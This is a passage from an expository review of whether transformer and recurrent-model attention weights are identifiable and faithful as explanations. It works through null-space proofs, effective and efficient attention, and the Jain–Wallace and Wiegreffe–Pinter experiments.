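A transformer head returns a vector, so an alternative weighting has to match many numbers instead of one. This makes alternatives rarer, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues used linear algebra in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) to prove that alternatives still exist when the text is long enough.

Let d_s be the number of tokens in the text and d_v the number of entries in a head's value vectors. After the head adds up the values, another matrix converts the result to the width of the model. We can instead apply that matrix to each value vector first and stack the results as the rows of a matrix T, one per token. If a is the list of weights for one position, the head's output there is aT.

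Adding a change ã to the weights leaves the output the same exactly when ãT = 0. The changes with this property make up the left null space of T, whose dimension is the number of rows minus the rank, or d_s − rank(T). The rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed d_v because every row of T is computed from a value vector with d_v entries. So the null space has at least d_s − d_v dimensions.

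The new weights must also add up to one, so the entries of ã must add up to zero. Brunner and colleagues enforce this by adding a column of ones to T. The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so at least d_s − d_v − 1 dimensions remain. With three tokens and one number per token, as in the table above, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

Finally, no weight may be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. The step can grow until some weight reaches zero. For each negative entry ã_i of the change, weight i reaches zero when the change is multiplied by a_i / |ã_i|, so the smallest of these ratios is the largest multiple allowed.

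That limit can be very tight. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights can barely fall before reaching zero. If one token has all the weight, a different weighting can give the same output only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. So for the heads with the sharpest attention maps, the alternatives may hardly differ from the original weighting, however many free dimensions the count gives.

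In BERT-Base, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, d_v is 64. A text of 128 tokens therefore leaves at least 63 free dimensions for each position in each head, and a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the head's output normally determines the weights uniquely. The model's final prediction may not determine them even for these short texts, because it contains much less information and different head outputs may lead to the same prediction.

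### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose to remove the part of the weights that the output does not depend on. They split each list of weights into a component inside the null space of T and a component at right angles to it:

a = a∥ + a⊥, with a∥T = 0 and therefore aT = a⊥T

The component a⊥ is called effective attention. Two weightings with the same output always have the same effective attention, because they differ only by a vector in the null space.

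In the three-word example, T is the column (3, 1, −1), and effective attention is the component of the weights along that column. The product of the weights and the column is 2.0, and the column's squared length is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. All three rows of the table therefore have the same effective attention, (2/11) × (3, 1, −1), or about (0.55, 0.18, −0.18). These numbers do not add to one, and one is negative. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the signs may carry useful information.

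Effective attention is the shortest vector that gives the right output, so one can calculate it from the output and T without knowing the weights. When the output is a single number, as in the example, effective attention is always proportional to the contributions. It would therefore rank "superb" first for any weighting with a positive score, even one that gave the word only 1% of the weight. Effective attention summarizes what the output reveals about the weights, but it does not identify which weights the model "really" used, since the model used all of them.

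For a head with 64 outputs, the summary given by effective attention is richer, and Brunner and colleagues found that it can differ a lot from the raw weights. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and agreed less as texts grew longer. Researchers had earlier noticed that heads in BERT's middle layers put a large share of their weight on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. That peak disappeared in effective attention, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. A likely reason is that the separator has a short value vector in these heads, so weight on it adds almost nothing to the output.

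Brunner and colleagues also examined one head on one passage, where the weight on the classification token at the start of the text also vanished from effective attention, but they warned against reading much into a single case. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the pattern on five language tasks. They confirmed that punctuation loses prominence, as does the separator in four of the five tasks, but found that the classification token gets about as much effective attention as raw attention.

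They also sorted attention maps by their overall shape. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes, where nearly every position puts its weight on the same token, made up 27.9% of the raw maps and 11.5% of the effective ones. Blocks, where tokens put their weight on others in the same sentence, made up 4.5% of the raw maps and 32.6% of the effective ones. The raw maps alone therefore give quite a different picture of what these heads do, which is at least a good reason not to treat weight on a separator as a sign of importance.

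### Efficient attention and its negative weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that negative weights are hard to interpret as shares. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that leave both the output and the total weight the same, so its weights always add up to one. In terms of the proof, they use the null space of T with the column of ones attached.

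In the three-word example, they would remove only the component along (1, −2, 1). All three rows of the table then reduce to about (0.58, 0.33, 0.08), a proper weighting that gives a weighted sum of 2.0.

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention never contains a negative weight, which would make it a probability distribution in every case. A small example shows that this is false. Let the three values be 0, 1 and 2, and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The output is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The changes that preserve the output and the total weight are again the multiples of (1, −2, 1), and the component to remove is

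(0.98 − 0.02 + 0.01) / 6 × (1, −2, 1) ≈ (0.16, −0.32, 0.16)

This leaves about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The numbers add up to one and give 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03, as they should, but the last one is negative.

The proof has an error in its induction. It shows the result for two weights and then reduces every longer list to a shorter one by writing the last weight in terms of the others. But the remaining weights no longer add up to one, and the two components of the shorter list are no longer at right angles, so the result for the shorter list does not apply.

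Even when all the weights are positive, efficient attention is biased toward uniform weights. Of all the lists of numbers that add up to one and give the model's output, it is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the closest to uniform. Naim and Asher report that their efficient weights are fairly uniform and suggest that this may explain why some classifiers do well with uniform weights. However, the projection would even out the weights of any model. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, it raises the middle word's weight from 1% to 33%.

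Naim and Asher argue that a faithful explanation needs identifiable weights, because otherwise one cannot say that different weights would have led to a different prediction. Efficient attention satisfies that condition. They took pairs of original and alternative weightings for classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute and found that the efficient versions are nearly the same when the predictions are. The algebra guarantees this result, which shows that the projection gives one answer for each output but does not establish whether that answer describes what the model relied on.

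### Weights that a head could compute

In all of these results, any list of non-negative numbers that adds up to one counts as a weighting. But a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues analyse how a head uses its weights but not how it produces them.

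The restriction is easiest to see when each query and key is a single number. A position with query q then gives the token with key k the score qk. If q is positive, the token with the largest key gets the most weight, and if q is negative, the token with the smallest key does. A token whose key lies in between can never get the most weight. So no such head could produce a map in which three positions give the most weight to "superb", "pleasant" and "slow" respectively.

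Suppose the keys of the three words are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. A query of 1 gives the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sum is 2.0. A larger query shifts weight towards "superb" and raises the sum, while a smaller query lowers it. Infinitely many weightings have a sum of 2.0, but with these keys, a query can produce only this one.

With longer keys the restriction is weaker but does not go away. The scores for a text form a square table with a row for each query and a column for each key. If queries and keys have d_k entries, the rank of this table is at most d_k. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) describes a related effect of small keys, where an ordinary head cannot score two token vectors by their plain dot product because the matrix that compares them has too low a rank. To test whether a head of a given size could have produced an alternative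 map, one can take the logarithms of the map's weights, which recovers the scores up to a constant in each row. The head could have produced the map only if some choice of these constants gives a table of rank d_k or less.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer and movie reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they generated 1,000 random alternative maps that all gave exactly the right head output. Every map needed a rank higher than 64, the number of entries in each key, so the head could not have produced any of them.

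This shows that typical alternatives are out of reach, but others may not be. The maps of rank 64 form a thin slice of the space of all maps, and random picks would miss it even if it held infinitely many alternatives, just as points picked at random in a room never lie exactly on a given sheet of paper.

Counting dimensions suggests that it does hold many. With 128 tokens, each of the 128 positions has 63 free dimensions, so the whole map has 8,064. Limiting the rank to 64 imposes (128 − 64) × (128 − 65) = 4,032 conditions, so 4,032 dimensions should remain. This is not a proof, because the conditions are not linear. For keys with 32 entries, the same calculation gives 96 × 95 = 9,120 conditions, more than the 8,064 dimensions available, so there should be no alternatives close to the original. This fits the main conclusion of Bhardwaj and colleagues that shorter keys make attention weights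 more identifiable.

Shorter keys need not make a model worse. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' one-layer classifier, accuracy on movie reviews was 88.4% when keys had one entry and 80.3% when they had 64. When they lengthened the value vectors from 64 entries to 512, the null space contained only the zero vector for reviews of up to about 380 tokens.

It is therefore worth asking in what sense an alternative weighting is possible:

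- It is *conceivable* if it is non-negative, adds up to one and gives the right output. This is all that the proof by Brunner and colleagues establishes.
- It is *producible* if a head of the same size, with other query and key matrices, would compute it from the same text.
- It is *actual* if this head computed it on this input. Only one weighting is actual.

If a different set of weights would give the same output, this shows only that the output did not require the actual weights. A head of this design could have given that output with the alternative weights only if it can produce them. Even if it can, ordinary training might never lead to them. Researchers have examined this question by searching for alternative weights in trained models.

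### What the whole function determines

If two heads weight one text differently but give the same output for it, they will usually give different outputs for other texts. A model's responses to every input are therefore much better evidence than a single output.

If a text has only one token, softmax must give it a weight of 1, so the output depends on the values and not on the queries or keys. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) first uses one-token inputs to determine the value matrices, then turns to longer inputs. A finite number of test inputs is enough to determine the function that a stack of attention layers computes.

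In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026), Konda examines whether a network's function also determines what happens inside it. Konda proves that it does for a simplified kind of network, a stack of any number of attention layers with one head each. The function fixes every layer's score matrix, which sets how strongly each pair of input vectors interacts, and the combined effect of all the value matrices. It therefore also fixes the attention weights on every input, even though infinitely many other weightings could give the same output on a single input.

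The attention scores do not determine the query and key matrices separately, because doubling every query and halving every key leaves every score unchanged. This changes only how the network stores the scores, so the attention maps stay the same.

The proof uses nearly uniform inputs. If every token is the same vector m, averaging changes nothing, and the output determines the combined value matrix. The proof then replaces the tokens with two slightly different vectors, m + εz and m − εz, for small ε. After one softmax layer, their average has shifted by an amount of order ε² that depends on the layer's score matrix, and the difference between them has shrunk to order ε³. The second layer starts from this smaller difference, so its first effect on the average is of order ε⁶, and the third layer's is of order ε¹⁸. Because each layer's effect first appears at a different order of ε, one can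 work out the first score matrix, subtract its effect exactly, and go on to the next.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network has no mask, no feed-forward blocks and no skip connections, which in a real transformer carry each vector past a layer unchanged.
- The function that turns scores into weights is known and smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic). Softmax qualifies.
- The combined value matrix is not zero, and every layer before the last gives at least some vector a non-zero score with itself. Only exceptional settings of the parameters violate this.

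The conclusion can fail completely when the last condition does not hold. If a layer's score matrix is zero, its weights are uniform and all tokens leave the layer as the same vector. Later layers then average identical vectors, so replacing their score matrices with any others would not change the output. These layers would still have attention maps, but no test of inputs and outputs could reveal anything about them.

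Even when the function determines the scores, the effects that reveal them can be too small to use. With ε = 0.1, the effects of order ε², ε⁶ and ε¹⁸ are roughly a hundredth, a millionth and a billionth of a billionth, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. Konda also calculated how quickly the output's response to small changes in the queries and keys falls as all the queries and keys shrink towards zero. Halving them divides the response to changes in the first layer by about 2, in the second by about 32 and in the third by about 131,000.

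In a numerical test with three layers, the parameters could affect the output in 52 independent ways, but standard arithmetic detected only 40. The other 12 all belonged to the last layer and appeared only when Konda calculated with 120 digits. In another test, everything about a two-layer network was known except one number in its final layer. Random noise of about 0.00000016 in the output was enough to make the typical error in estimating that number larger than the number itself. So if an experimenter changes something inside a network and sees no change in the output, the output may not depend on it, or may depend on it too weakly to detect.

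Skip connections counteract this shrinking, and Konda did not study trained models, so these figures do not apply directly to real language models. They do show that a parameter can be uniquely determined in theory but practically impossible to measure.

### Several heads at once

Real transformers have many heads in each layer, which adds another kind of ambiguity. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that in general one cannot recover the parameters of a multi-head layer from its outputs, even if one can choose the inputs freely.

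If two attention heads have the same score matrix, they always have the same attention weights, and the output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. One can therefore merge them into one head, or drop both if their values cancel. The remaining heads then all have different score matrices, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that their outputs can't cancel or replace one another on every input, so the function determines the reduced list of heads. It doesn't determine the original list, which could, for example, include two heads with clear, sensible attention maps whose effects always cancel.

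These results assume that the experimenter can feed in any vectors at all. Actual texts are more limited, since they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary at fixed positions, and this can bring the ambiguity back. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, give an example in which the next token depends on the previous two, x_1 and x_2, through two matrices A_1 and A_2. The obvious solution has one head for each token, and the heads' outputs add up to

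A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2

But suppose one head puts weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two tokens and uses the matrix 2A_1 − A_2, while the other puts weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on them and uses 2A_2 − A_1. Multiplying out and adding gives A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2 again. The two solutions agree on every text, but their attention maps show each head attending to one token in the first solution and to both in the second.

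Yüksel and colleagues trained small transformers with three heads to see which kind of solution training finds. Each token in the training sequences depended on the previous twelve, which were divided into three groups of four that differed in importance. At first every head spread its weight evenly. By step 60 all three concentrated on the most important group, by step 300 one had moved to the second most important, and by step 1,000 each head concentrated on a different group. Training consistently arrived at this sparse solution, although many others would have predicted the tokens equally well.

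The heads began as a shared group and divided up the work later. In a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues show that when a head begins to leave the group, it still reads from the old positions while its value matrix is already changing to suit the new ones. This adds an unwanted term to the output, and the other heads adjust their own value matrices to cancel it. An attention map from that stage would show weight on positions whose effects partly cancel between heads.

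In this case, knowledge about training helps to choose between explanations that fit equally well, because someone who guessed that each head reads one group would have been right. But the preference is not a general law. When Yüksel and colleagues let the groups overlap, more than one sparse solution could exist, and which one the model learned could depend on its random starting point.

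## Experiments that replace a model's attention weights

The algebra shows that alternative weightings exist, but not whether they differ much from a trained model's own weights or whether training would ever produce them. Jain and Wallace studied these questions in 2019, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter, and their two papers began the dispute over attention as an explanation. Both teams used small single-task models. Most were recurrent classifiers like the one that scored the movie review, and none was a transformer.

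Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven two-class tasks. The texts were IMDb movie reviews, single sentences from reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), news articles (AG News), posts about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), tweets that might report a drug's side effects, and hospital discharge summaries. One classifier sorted the summaries by whether the patient had diabetes, and another by type of anemia. They also trained models to answer questions about a text and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

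### Comparing attention with other importance scores

If attention weights show which words matter, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

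On 20 Newsgroups, the average τ with a recurrent encoder was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. A τ of 0.08 means the rankings agreed on only about 54% of pairs. With an averaging encoder, which transforms each word separately, τ was about 0.65, so the rankings agreed on more than 80% of pairs. Across all tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders.

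Much of this gap follows from how the models are built. Let c_s again be the contribution of position s, meaning what the weighted sum would be if that position had all the weight. With the weights held fixed, a small change in word t affects the sum through every position whose hidden state contains some of that word:

effect of word t = a_1 × (effect on c_1) + … + a_T × (effect on c_T)

With an averaging encoder, word t affects only c_t, so its gradient is the attention weight a_t times the effect on c_t. This guarantees some agreement between weights and gradients. A recurrent encoder mixes information across positions, so a word can have a large effect through the weights on other positions. Jain and Wallace also suspect that this mixing causes the low correlations. The low correlations are a good reason not to use a recurrent model's weights to judge which words were important, but they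 don't show that the weights on the hidden states were unimportant.

Jain and Wallace admit that many irrelevant words could lower τ, and that the rankings might still agree well on the top few words, which are the ones people notice in a heat map. However, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, which would be odd if noise from irrelevant words were the only reason for the low τ.

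Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing, but later researchers questioned the method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of importance measures, and objected that comparing measures this way assumes that one of them is nearly ideal. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods of scoring words by importance. The researchers changed the text and observed the effect on the model's prediction. One method did best when they deleted the top-ranked words, another when they replaced those words with likely substitutes, and the third when they blanked out low-ranked words. Low agreement between attention and a single importance measure may therefore be due as much to that measure as to attention.

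### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace next randomly shuffled the model's attention weights among the positions in each text, kept the hidden states the same and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. The median change was 0.006 for the review with "what a waste of time". It was also small for many other texts, even though one word had a large weight.

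In these texts, the classifier's output did not depend on the original placement of the attention weight. It may still have depended on the heavily weighted word, since the encoder could have spread that word's meaning across the hidden states.

In the same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith made a more targeted change. They set a trained model's largest attention weights to zero and counted how many they had to remove before the decision changed, according to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). They often had to remove so many that they considered attention a poor way to find what was responsible for an output.

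### Searching for very different weights

To find the "was" weighting, Jain and Wallace searched for several alternative sets of weights per text at once, maximizing their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights and from one another. They allowed the prediction to change by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. For each text, they reported the largest divergence from the original among the alternatives that stayed within this limit.

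For many texts the divergence was close to its maximum of 0.69, which means the replacement weights were almost entirely on different words from the original ones. When the original weights were concentrated on a few words, very different weights were only slightly harder to find.

In one example, a model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to say where Sandra is. It puts most of its weight on the second "garden". A search for alternative weights moved that weight to the first "garden", and the answer hardly changed. Both positions hold the same word, so the model can answer correctly using the sentence about John.

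The diabetes task was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction falls if the model gives them too little weight.

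An invented example shows why this would make the two classes so different. Suppose the word "insulin" contributes 6 and every other word contributes −3. With a weight of 0.7 on "insulin", the weighted sum is 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3, and the score is 0.964. To keep the score within 0.01 of that, the weight on "insulin" must stay between about 0.67 and 0.74. Only the remaining weight can move freely among the other words, so the divergence can't exceed about 0.22. In a summary without "insulin", every word contributes −3, so any weighting gives the same score.

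A heat map can therefore be a nearly unique explanation of a model's positive prediction but an arbitrary explanation of its negative prediction. The model makes the negative prediction because a word is missing, and highlighting the words that are present cannot show that.

### The objection that attention is not a free-standing part

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this search chose the weights independently of the scoring function that normally computes them, although training had adapted that function and the rest of the model to each other. The search also ran separately for each text, so it produced a set of weights for each one but no single model that would compute them all. Pruthi and colleagues add that nobody would rely on these weights as explanations, because the model does not produce them.

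The alternative weightings still show that the readout did not need the original ones. But Jain and Wallace also call them equally plausible explanations of the prediction, and the objection to that claim succeeds. An explanation of how the model got from the review to 0.01 has to include the step that computed the weights, and that step put the weight on "waste".

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't be a causal explanation at all, because one cannot change it while keeping every other variable the same. This seems too strong for the movie classifier. The hidden states are computed before the weights, so replacing the weights leaves them unchanged and affects only the weighted sum and what follows from it. A more modest worry is that the new sum may be unlike any the readout received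 in training.

### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. To check first whether the tasks need attention at all, they trained classifiers whose attention weights were always equal and compared them with ordinary ones. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

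| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. They nearly agree with Jain and Wallace about the two datasets they dropped. Their argument also means that results from such tasks may not carry over to tasks where models rely more on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that translation models get much worse when their attention weights are made equal.

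However, a classifier trained with equal attention weights can adapt to them, for example by making the hidden states at informative words larger. Its success shows that the task can be done without learned attention, but a classifier that learned its attention weights may still depend on them.

To measure how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed that set their starting values, then compared their attention weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes dataset, they varied a lot for negative cases, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less impressive. But this variation doesn't make the attention maps more trustworthy, because if a new random start changes which words are highlighted, we can't learn much from the highlighting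 about which words indicate that a patient has no diabetes.

### Training a whole model to attend elsewhere

To answer their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, which they call an adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. Training minimised this loss, added up over the texts:

loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_base) − λ KL(a_new, a_base)

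The first term raises the loss as the new model's prediction moves away from the original model's, and the second lowers it as the new model's attention weights move away from the original ones. λ sets how much a change in the weights counts relative to a change in the prediction. The new model uses one set of parameters for every text, so its attention weights can't be chosen separately for each one.

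On IMDb, an adversary reached an F1 of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. The original model's F1 was 0.902. The results for other values of λ show how far this can go:

| λ | IMDb F1 | IMDb divergence | Diabetes F1 | Diabetes divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.043 | 0.779 | 0.098 |
| 0.0005 | 0.905 | 0.141 | 0.759 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
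| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.691 | 0.645 | 0.693 |

With λ at 0, the second model was trained only to copy the original's predictions, and its weights stayed close to the original ones, so training seems not to choose arbitrarily among the possible weightings. But with a small λ, which rewarded different weights, the IMDb model moved most of its attention to other words and classified reviews just as well. Even at a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, its F1 was higher than with equal weights. The diabetes model's F1 fell much more, which fits the idea that its predictions depend on a few words.

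Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but say that the earlier search exaggerated how easy. The search found weights that differed more from the originals, with less change in the prediction, than a model trained as an adversary could achieve. For a positive review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary for general readers, they say that different weights can be found but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed.

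The objection about free-standing weights doesn't apply to the adversary, but the adversary is a different model, with new parameters in its encoder, scoring function and readout. Its encoder might store the verdict in the hidden state at "was", in which case a large weight there would correctly reflect how the adversary works. The original model might still rely on the hidden state at "waste". The experiment therefore shows what the data and the architecture allow, but not what the original model relies on.

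The adversary supports a conclusion about the original model's attention map only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that explains the two models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. The assumption is false in general, since a loop and a formula can both add the numbers from 1 to 100 but work differently. When two models work differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. The assumption is especially doubtful for classifiers with two classes because, as Ju and colleagues point out, even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

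### Models known to rely on certain words

Retraining can show more if the researchers know in advance which words a model needs. Pruthi and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies and labelled each female or male solely by its pronouns. A recurrent classifier got 100% of the labels right and put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. A classifier trained on the same texts with the pronouns hidden got 63.3% right.

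They then trained a classifier with a penalty for attention on pronouns:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the pronouns)

The new classifier still got every label right, with almost no attention weight on the pronouns. It must have used them, because the other words are not enough for perfect accuracy. So a model can use a word even when its attention weight on that word is tiny.

Pruthi and colleagues explain how this is possible. A recurrent encoder can pass information about a pronoun to neighbouring positions, which then receive the attention weight. If the model can't pass information between positions, it can make the pronouns' vectors larger to compensate for their small weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 500 adds as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 10. This can mislead people who check a model for bias. In one study, similar manipulation led participants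 to believe that an occupation classifier did not rely on gender when it did.

Such manipulation has limits. In another task, they attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each movie review. Penalising attention to the review reduced the recurrent classifier's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

These results show that attention maps are unsafe to rely on when the person who trained the model may have wanted to hide something. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Without the penalty, the pronoun classifier put nearly all its attention weight on the words it needed.

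### Weights as a guide for a simpler model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that computed them. They built a simpler classifier that transforms each word separately, so that no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. They then made it combine the words using fixed weights from various sources, both in training and in testing. These were its F1 scores:

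| Source of the weights | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original model's weights guided the simpler model better than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse than the original's on three of the four tasks, but did as well on anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to the large share of positive examples and to a few telling words, which make the original weights hard to replace. The anemia adversary's weights had also moved less than the other adversaries' weights. The diabetes comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, which was already a worse classifier than the original model,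 with an F1 of 0.690.

This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, but only weak evidence that they are faithful, because the simpler classifier is not the model the weights are supposed to explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the weights seem to capture a kind of word importance that does not depend on the model, whereas faithfulness is about one particular model.

Attention weights can be faithful to the model that produced them and still work poorly in a simpler classifier. If the adversary's encoder moves the information in "waste" to the hidden state at "was", a high weight there correctly reflects what the adversary uses. The simpler classifier applies the same weight to the word "was" alone, which carries almost no information.

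Attention weights can also help a simpler classifier without marking the words that matter. The recurrent model processes the whole review before it computes its weights, so the weights can indicate its prediction. Suppose it put most of its weight on "the" in every positive review and on "of" in every negative one. The simpler classifier would only have to learn to associate "the" with positive reviews and "of" with negative ones to perform very well.

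Bai, Liang and colleagues showed in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) that training can produce such a code. They let a classifier of IMDb reviews put weight only on a review's first five words and on four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", that appeared in every review. The extra tokens carried no information about the film, but the part of the model that computed the weights had access to the whole review. In the version that added up the weighted words, "A" received 68.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. In negative reviews, "B", "C" and "D" together received more than 93%. Later layers could therefore tell positive reviews from negative ones by which extra tokens had the weight.

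Bai and colleagues suggest training the later layers with random attention weights first, then freezing them and training only the attention, so that the later layers can't learn a code. Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't do this in their test. Their result could have arisen without a code, since weights that pick out words like "waste" would also help a simpler classifier, but we can't tell from the F1 scores alone whether it did.

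### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians already knew that different models can predict equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after an Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, so a reader would draw completely different conclusions from them about which variables are important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with different random starting weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different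 picture of the data.

A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026). Wiegreffe and Pinter's more successful adversarial models resemble members of such a set, except that they also had to match the original model's prediction on each text. Jain and Wallace's weightings are different because they came from a search, not from another trained model.

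The Rashomon effect makes it hard to learn about the world from a model that predicts well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that it would prevent people from determining which model generated their data. But people can still tell which variables a given equation uses. Although a neural network is much harder to read than a linear equation, what it relies on also doesn't depend on whether other models predict equally well.

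*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) quotes a definition of the Rashomon effect that includes "the absence of evidence to elevate one above others". This definition fits the film *Rashomon*, where nobody can replay the crime, but researchers who have a network can run it again, change its parts and try new inputs.

New inputs can reveal real differences between models that seem equivalent. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes programs that choose a series of actions. Some behaved identically in their original environment but differently when it changed. Importance scores had credited their identical behaviour to different features, and that difference alone was not a good reason to reject the scores.

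### How recent work reads the dispute

Recent papers draw quite different conclusions from these experiments. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) concludes that the adversarial models disproved the idea that a prediction has only one explanation. These models can show little more than that.

Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, go further. They say that the alternative weightings fundamentally undermine attention maps as causal explanations, though they note that people still widely use the maps for debugging. Their discussion omits Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. At the other extreme, the physics paper *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings, but the other papers give little sign of such a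 consensus.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the dispute as largely resolved. In their account, Wiegreffe and Pinter separated plausibility from faithfulness and argued that causal intervention is necessary, which led researchers to test attention heads by removing them. This oversimplifies the history. Wiegreffe and Pinter did separate the two ideas, but their tests rely mainly on training new models, and they concluded that whether attention explains an output depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Kadem and Zheng also say that the 2019 search showed that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, but it showed only that they can give the same output.

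Intervention is still the right approach to questions about what a model relies on, though it may not settle them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that one effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what a component does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question of attention contested and notes that the early studies mostly used classifiers, so it tests interventions on language models instead.

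Bastings and Filippova observe that most people in the dispute wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction. They see no compelling reason to use attention for this purpose, because other methods score the input words by following the whole computation from input to output, and attention is only one step of it. They acknowledge that some of those methods have proved unreliable too.

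## Predictions that can be credited to different input features

Explanations in terms of the input itself have rivals too, even when a model has no attention and only two inputs.

Suppose two models, f and g, take the same inputs: x_1 is 1 if a patient's file mentions diabetes and 0 if not, and x_2 is the same for insulin. Model f outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Model g copies x_1. If every file in the data mentions both or neither, x_1 always equals x_2, so f and g give the same output for every file.

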